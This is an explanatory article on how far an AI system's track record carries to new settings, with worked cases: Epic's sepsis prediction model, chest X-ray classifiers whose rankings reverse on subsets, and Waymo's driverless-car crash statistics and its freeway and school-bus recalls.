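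An operator can see a model's forecast in time to act, but sorting cases by that forecast can miss the worst failures. When FourCastNet was trained without strong storms, it forecast strong storms as moderate, so its worst failures would have looked like routine forecasts. To catch such cases, an operator can check before running the forecast whether a storm's central pressure is already below anything in the tropical training data. If the storm is still weak, a physics-based forecast made at the same time may show it deepening while the AI forecast does not, and the operator can see that disagreement days before the storm arrives.

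## Hospital models: a sepsis alarm and chest X-ray classifiers

Hospital models, unlike weather models, take many of their inputs from decisions that people have already made, such as which tests doctors and nurses order and which drugs they give. A hospital model can therefore build up a good record partly by repeating what the staff already know. Researchers at the University of Michigan found signs of this in a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals use. Chest X-ray classifiers raise the separate question of whether the model with the best record at one hospital is also the best choice for another.

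### What the sepsis alarm predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are hard to tell from those of other illnesses. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan.

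More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which offers its customers a model that warns of sepsis. Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, an article in the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software reads each patient's age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The model, a logistic regression, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

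Epic told customers that the model had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. Pick at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model 1. (The curve in the name plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold.)

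The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a hospital can't change it by moving the threshold. It also doesn't depend on how rare sepsis is. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, and an alarm catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, only 17% of its alerts are correct.

### An outside test

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 stays in the university's own hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine about eight of them to find one case. If staff had re-examined patients at every alert to find sepsis that began within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

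Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's may come from how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and counted only scores from before a patient met it. Singh told IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. Epic's record was for a different task, recognising sepsis at about the time a doctor did, so the fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 does not measure how much accuracy the model lost by moving to Michigan.

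Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold low, which produces more false alarms. The objection is fair about the number of alerts, but the threshold they used, 6, was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have missed more cases and would not have changed the AUC.

According to figures in Healthcare Innovation, 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught did not receive antibiotics in time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. The same was true of 40% of the 1,709 patients it missed. The model therefore caught about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated in time, but only about 21% of the others, for whom a warning could have done the most good.

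### Warnings before the doctors acted

Three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made this comparison systematically. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the same university's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and looked for the first sign that a clinician suspected it. The signs they counted were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then scored the same model on three sets of predictions.

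| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after patients already had sepsis, so it overstates how well the model predicts sepsis in advance. The AUC of 0.62 agrees with the earlier Michigan study. For patients whom staff did not yet seem to suspect of having sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, and early alerts were right 5% of the time, so they gave staff almost no information.

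Kamran and colleagues think the model picked up clinicians' suspicions from the record. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the record, the score rises, and the software alerts the doctor. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs, which for this model included antibiotics, contain traces of the answer. When the team counted only predictions made before the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when their suspicion is strong, the AUC fell to 0.53, but it fell only to 0.61 when the cutoff was the first order for fluids.

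A competing explanation is that the record holds less information early in a stay, so any model would do worse then. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. To test this explanation, the team compared patients with similar numbers of orders. The model still did worse before treatment at every level, though the gap narrowed as orders increased. The team also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

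If the thinner data hurt both models' performance equally, it accounts for 9 of the 15 points the Epic model lost, and borrowed suspicion accounts for the other 6. Both models may also have done worse because each stay was counted at its highest score before the cut-off. For most sepsis patients the cut-off came within hours of admission, whereas patients with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders were scored for the whole stay and had more chances to reach a high score. This might be why the AUC fell slightly below 0.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence that early alerts were useless at Michigan than it is of why they were useless.

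When an alert arrives, staff can see whether the patient shows any sign of treatment yet, whereas people using a weather forecast can't know in advance whether the weather will break a record. A hospital could therefore keep separate track records for alerts about patients already being treated and alerts about patients not yet treated, and use the second to decide how far to trust the alarm for early warning.

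### An inaccurate alarm can still help

Epic has pointed to studies of patient outcomes. One, at Prisma Health in South Carolina, linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths among 11,500 patients. In another, a randomised study in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, the warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Siwicki reported in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients there received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere that found patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

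These results are compatible with the poor accuracy figures, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion can still get a pharmacist to prepare the drug sooner. The benefit then depends on who receives the alert and what they do next, so a hospital that installs the software without having pharmacists act on the alerts has little reason to expect the same result.

### The second version

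Epic told the trade publication Becker's (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began developing a new version in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared. It released that version in August 2022. The model is now a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that combines a suspected infection with signs of failing organs. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use.

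Epic's own tests of version 2 of its sepsis model gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

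| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

This time the model performed about as well as the vendor had reported. Three of the four AUCs were within or above Epic's range, and Michigan's was just below it. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. By this measure Epic has largely fixed the fault that Kamran and colleagues found.

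Although the AUCs agreed, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that borrowed Emory's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The model did best where more of the sepsis had begun before patients reached the wards, and worse at the two specialist centres, which treat more complicated cases. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the first version across nine hospitals, with lower accuracy where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital knows its own mix of patients before it buys the software, so it can use these results to choose a closer reference class than "all hospitals".

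This record leaves out some kinds of case. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals that skip this step. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, which is a simple form of abstention. The study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time, and they made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The study's version of Sepsis-3 requires both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor recognised counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

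The alerts were live during the study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched from version 1, which suggests that this effect was small, at least compared with the effect of version 1's alerts.

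Tuttle, Maas and colleagues avoided this problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) by testing version 2 while it ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without local tuning. They evaluated the same predictions in two ways. The usual method uses one score per patient, which is the highest from the eight hours before onset for sepsis patients and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. The other method measures, at each hour, how well the highest score from the past two hours predicts sepsis in the next eight for each patient then in hospital. This gave an average AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

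The usual method chooses which scores to count based on the outcome, as in the test of record-breaking weather, but here the choice favours the model. It ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient set off days earlier, and most patients without sepsis go home within hours, before the software has had many chances to flag them. A nurse who sees an alert doesn't know whether sepsis will begin in eight hours or never. The hourly method is closer to what the nurse knows, though its results depend on how far ahead it looks. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score didn't benefit from most sepsis appearing soon after admission.

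Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to avoid overloading staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alarms silencing later alerts that would have been correct.

The overall AUC of 0.86 also masked weaker performance in a group that anyone could have identified in advance. Among patients over 69, who accounted for 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. The overall figure could stay high because each older sepsis patient was compared mostly with younger patients, who are at much lower risk and so are easy to rank lower. Doctors on a ward for the elderly have only older patients to compare.

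Even a correct alert can come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a survey than during a busy shift. Still, the typical warning came only 1.9 hours before onset at Emory and 4.2 hours before onset at MetroHealth, the two sites where version 2 had its highest AUCs.

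### Accuracy on the line

Version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, even though both models' accuracy varied from one system to the next. The models' ranking carried over better than their scores, which is a common pattern in machine learning and the best evidence that a track record can be useful in a new setting.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On ImageNet, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their ranking barely changed. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found the same pattern for many more models and several larger changes in the data, including wildlife photographs from new camera locations. They called it accuracy on the line because plotting the models' accuracy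 on new data against their accuracy on old data gives nearly a straight line. They also reported exceptions, such as detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital.

The line is straightest if one first stretches the accuracy scale near its ends, since going from 98% to 99% is harder than going from 50% to 51%. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. Accuracy on the line means that, for every model f,

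|Φ⁻¹(old accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(new accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

where a is a positive constant and ε is small. Nothing in this condition requires the old and new accuracies to be equal. Models can all lose a third of their accuracy and still be on a line. For someone choosing among models, that may be enough, because the best one on old data will still be about the best on new data. Someone deciding whether to use any of them needs the new accuracy itself.

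In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Damien Teney and colleagues used a more varied collection of models and found real datasets on which accuracy on old and new data moved in opposite directions. They disputed the conclusion of many researchers that harmful shortcuts seem to be rare if better models nearly always stay better on new data. Those researchers reasoned that a model that scores well on old data by using a shortcut feature, such as the grass under a cow, should lose its advantage or fall behind on new data.

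### Searching for the cases where the ranking reverses

The ranking on new data is also usually based on an average. In this invented example, 70% of the X-rays at a new hospital are ordinary and 30% show patients with tubes or other devices.

| Model | Old hospital | New, ordinary | New, with devices | New, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 60% | 70.5% |
| B | 85% | 82% | 55% | 73.9% |
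| C | 90% | 89% | 50% | 77.3% |

The overall ranking carries over perfectly, but model C is the worst choice for patients with devices. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without knowing in advance what their members have in common.

They begin by training hundreds or thousands of varied models on the old data and measuring each one's accuracy on old examples held back from training. Next, they run every model on every new example and record which answers are right. They then choose a number S and look for the S new examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation, across models, with accuracy on old data. There are far too many possible sets to try them all. The method instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all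 the weights together, in small steps, to reduce

correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strongly it does so. By the end, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and the examples with weights near 1 form the subset.

For each benchmark, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
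|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to predict whether an X-ray showed any of a set of medical conditions, then tested them on a fifth collection from a different hospital system. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 for all the new X-rays, but −0.60 for the 55,000 in the subset. Models that were better overall tended to do worse on patients with problems of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with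 an enlarged central chest area, which contains the heart. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

That is stronger than what the team measured. A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency for better models to do worse, and even −0.60 leaves many exceptions. The correlation also describes average accuracy across the subset, not accuracy on each film. Because the search has to reach S films, it can combine a core of films that strongly reverse the models' ranking with many on which good and bad models do about equally well. The 77% is therefore an upper estimate of how many patients would be better off with a lower-ranked model.

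The losses must also be fairly small compared with the gains elsewhere. If better models lose accuracy on 77% of the films and still do better overall, each percentage point lost on those films must come with a gain of more than three points on the other 23%. A hospital choosing one model for everyone would still do well to take the one with the best average accuracy, but it would do better to also find out which patients get less accurate readings as a result.

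### Whether the search creates what it finds

One objection is that anyone free to choose 55,000 of the 71,433 films could find a set that makes the good models look bad. Every model makes some errors by chance, and a search can collect the films that the top models happened to get wrong.

To guard against this, the researchers chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on a separate group. Bad luck specific to individual models in the first group would not recur in the second. In a harder version of the test, the two groups came from different families of neural network. The strength of the correlation changed, but the conclusion held. It also held when the researchers used only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models can't be responsible.

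The team also tried other ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that the most models got wrong, so the reversed subsets are not just collections of hard cases. Separate searches for different values of S selected many of the same examples. Among the X-rays, 39% of the subset showed no medical condition, against 38% of the full collection. That rules out the simplest artefact, that the subset is mostly healthy patients and the better models are just more likely to report disease.

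These checks show that the reversal is real for these films and for models trained on these data, but it might not appear in the hospital's next 70,000 films, because the researchers held back models but not images. A stronger test would be to find what the reversed films have in common in half of the collection, use that to pick films from the other half, and see whether the ranking reverses there. Wrong labels are another possible cause of the reversal, because better models are more likely to give the true answer and have it marked as an error. Mislabelling could hardly affect most of the collection, but it could contribute to the core of the subset.

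The missing test matters in practice because OODSelect needs the right answers for the new cases, so a radiologist can't use it to find out which group a new patient belongs to. The clinical records help only slightly, since one category of pleural disease appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of all films. The wildlife photographs are easier to sort. The subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the photographs left out resembled the training data, with a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. A park ranger could therefore use "infrared" as a case type for new photographs.

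The team used a separate network that measures image similarity to pick the new images least like the old ones. These images showed none of the weak or negative correlations found with OODSelect. An image can look unusual and still be easy to classify, and an ordinary-looking one can lack the feature that the best models relied on.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that learn from images paired with text and had not been trained specifically on these tasks. These models' rankings carried over even to the reversed subsets, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the models are robust, because they may have already seen X-rays from both hospitals, or from neither. Still, the result fits the idea that the reversal comes from something particular to the old training data.

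### Shortcuts and ties

Suppose technicians at the old hospital put a small mark on 95% of the films that show a disease and on 5% of the others. A model that uses only the mark is 95% accurate there, and a model that uses only the lungs is 90% accurate. Anyone choosing by track record would pick the first. At a new hospital that doesn't use the mark, the first model misses every sick patient, while the second is still 90% accurate. Real models use both the mark and the lungs, and those that rely more on the mark score higher at the old hospital but lower on sick patients at the new one. OODSelect looks for this reversal. Average accuracy at the two hospitals can still rise together across models if those with the best scores are also better at interpreting lungs in general.

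Training rewards this behaviour. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the model with the lowest possible error on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and fail on another. More training data from the old hospital would not help, because the mark is the better predictor there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies two mechanisms, one geometric and one statistical, by which ordinary training makes a classifier rely on such features even in very easy tasks. The paper leaves open whether a single remedy could deal with both.

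The antibiotic orders in Epic's first model worked in a similar way, but their link to sepsis is just as strong at a new hospital, so moving the model there may not expose the problem. The model fails at every hospital on patients whom nobody has treated yet.

If the mark is only 90% reliable, both models score 90% at the old hospital, and testing them on more films from there won't tell them apart. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score don't determine which of several quite different models the developers get. The team trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Models in a set scored nearly the same on familiar data but differed much more on harder tests, such as reading retinal photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The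 track record of one such model is therefore weak evidence about another from the same developer, even if the data, design and score are the same.

A hospital can learn something about such a tie before it has any confirmed diagnoses by running both models on its own films and picking out those on which they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one model must be wrong about each of these films, so a radiologist who reads them first will soon see which model is wrong more often. Films on which the models agree are less informative, since both models may rely on the same mark.

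## Driverless cars: a good safety record and rare road situations

Outside tests have largely confirmed the good safety record of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, whereas they sharply lowered the accuracy figures for Epic's first sepsis alarm. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. The ban is compatible with the 82% figure because that figure covers injuries on city streets, while the ban was a response to a rare situation on freeways, where the cars had not yet hurt anyone.

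### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes the comparison on a web page and updates it as new data come in. The data on its own crashes come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways).

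Waymo adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Waymo also weights the human rate by where its taxis drive, because they spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often. This table shows injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
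|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's highest rate is less than twice its lowest, while the highest human rate is more than three times the lowest. So the cars' record carried over fairly well from city to city, and the percentage reductions vary mostly because the human rates vary.

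Waymo's totals imply about 183 injury crashes, against 1,024 expected from human drivers. If crashes are independent, a count of 183 has a 95% confidence interval of about 157 to 212. If the human rate is treated as known, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. The totals also imply 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against an expected 58. That is a 95% reduction, but with so few crashes the interval runs from about 85% to 99%.

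These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the adjustments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the reduction is 82% without any such correction. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it a suitable comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo's cars replace the present mix of drivers. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive or take a taxi would want a comparison with similar drivers, but Waymo points out that nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive.

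Waymo also breaks the crashes down by type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 for humans. That reduction is much smaller, but Waymo reports a reduction in every type of injury crash it lists, so a few types are unlikely to account for the whole result. The breakdown does not help decide which trips the cars should refuse, because the type of a crash is known only after it happens.

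### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes in the companies' 2021 to 2024 reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

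The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be correct because they count different crashes and Waymo's covers more years, but anyone quoting either should say which crashes it counts.

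Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

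*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers, so it doesn't need mileage data. This method can't show who crashes more often, but a type of crash that has fallen more than the rest should make up a smaller share of the total. The paper's results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't work out its competitors' crash rates.

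### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, and the American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

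Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but this proves something about deaths only if there were none. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison for city taxis because it covers every kind of road and vehicle.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence would require observing (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars drove roughly 92 million miles in their four largest cities in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years. If the cars had a fifth of the human death rate, reaching 96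 deaths would take five times as long.

Engineers on a system safety mailing list raised two objections to such calculations. The first, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that safe driving only adds to the confidence already earned through design and testing, and the result depends heavily on how strong that earlier confidence was. This resembles the case for informative priors. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the arithmetic holds only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the people they are compared with.

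Thomas's condition matters most for rare situations. If a situation makes up 0.1% of all miles (an assumed figure, chosen for easy arithmetic), 270 million miles include 270,000 miles of it. At the average human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, we would expect about one injury crash in that distance, with a 36% chance of none. Even a record of no injury crashes in this situation could rule out only rates above about 11 per million miles, three times the human average. Matching Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles within the situation would take 275 billion miles of ordinary driving.

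Poor performance in this situation would hardly change the total either. If Waymo's cars crashed at ten times the average human rate in this situation, they would have about 10 injury crashes there. Adding these to the 183 would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 81%.

### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December Waymo filed a recall, which for its cars usually means a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would sometimes drive on while its lights were still flashing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported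 that all 3,067 cars had received the update by 17 November. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes.

The problem continued after the update, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Even a lower failure rate could have produced most of the incidents, because the cars drove many more miles after the update. They drove for nearly a year, and the fleet's weekly mileage had grown from about 2 million in autumn 2025 to 3.5 million or more in early 2026.

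On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars and reported over a dozen such incidents. In some of them, the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Freeway rides resumed later in the year. Rivers (2026) cites the latest recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and reports that the cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

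Two incidents in particular led to California's order. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars, though it had no fix yet. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

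Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". One can make a statistical case for that view. Searching a long record for the situations with the worst results will turn up some that look bad by chance, and the published counts omit the closures that the cars handled correctly. Human drivers also drive into work zones and pass school buses, so a fair comparison would need their failure rates too.

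But chance is a poor explanation, because Waymo and its regulators had identified both situations before the later failures. The June recall named closed freeway lanes months before the incidents of October and November. Later failures in a situation already identified are much stronger evidence of a weakness than a cluster found in old data. However, the number of incidents overstates the number of separate tests, since the three cars on Highway 101 ran similar software and entered the same closure.

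### The operating domain

A driverless car's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which its permit allows it to work. It usually specifies an area and may also specify kinds of road, speeds or weather. Limiting the permit in this way is an example of trusting a system only for certain types of case.

In California, the manufacturer proposes the domain in which its cars may drive, and the DMV decides whether to accept it. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. To drive in a larger area, the manufacturer must submit an amended application and wait for approval. The commission regulates the passenger service, not the driving.

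Waymo's domain has grown in steps. In 2022 it covered San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, more of the San Francisco Peninsula, including San José, in March 2025, and further areas in both halves of the state in November 2025. Expanding in steps lets a company check its record in one place before relying on it in the next. Waymo's rates of injury crashes on city streets are similar across its five areas, which suggests that this approach has worked for those crashes.

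The order of November 2026 removed freeways from the domain and left the rest of it unchanged. The cars have a long record on surface streets, and what happened on the freeways gave little reason to discard it. That record was no reason to keep the freeways open, however, because Waymo leaves them out of its comparison, having driven too few miles on them. The 82% figure would have been the same however the cars behaved there.

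These cars failed to recognise closed lanes, so they could not reliably follow a rule to stay out of them. A ban on all freeways is easier to follow because a car can always tell from its map whether a route uses one. However, the ban also gives up a great many ordinary freeway miles that the cars might have driven safely.

The same choice came up over school buses. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours and said that Waymo refused, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Recalls 3,067 Robotaxis Over Software That Passed Stopped School Buses*. The pause would have prevented many harmless trips, but it would not have relied on the cars to behave correctly around a bus. California has since adopted a narrower measure for emergencies, which lets local officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and not enter, according to Sierra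 Daily News. If road crews could notify the cars of closures in the same way, regulators could keep the cars out of closures without banning them from freeways.

To regain permission to drive on freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV is asking for evidence about the types of cases that went wrong, which another 100 million miles of city driving would not supply. A targeted test could be short. If the cars handled about 300 varied closures in a row without an error, that would show with 95% confidence that they fail on fewer than 1% of closures, provided the test closures were independent and resembled those on real freeways.

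### What the average settles

Waymo argues that its overall crash rate already reflects difficult situations. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. The company says its crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if its cars couldn't handle many of these situations.

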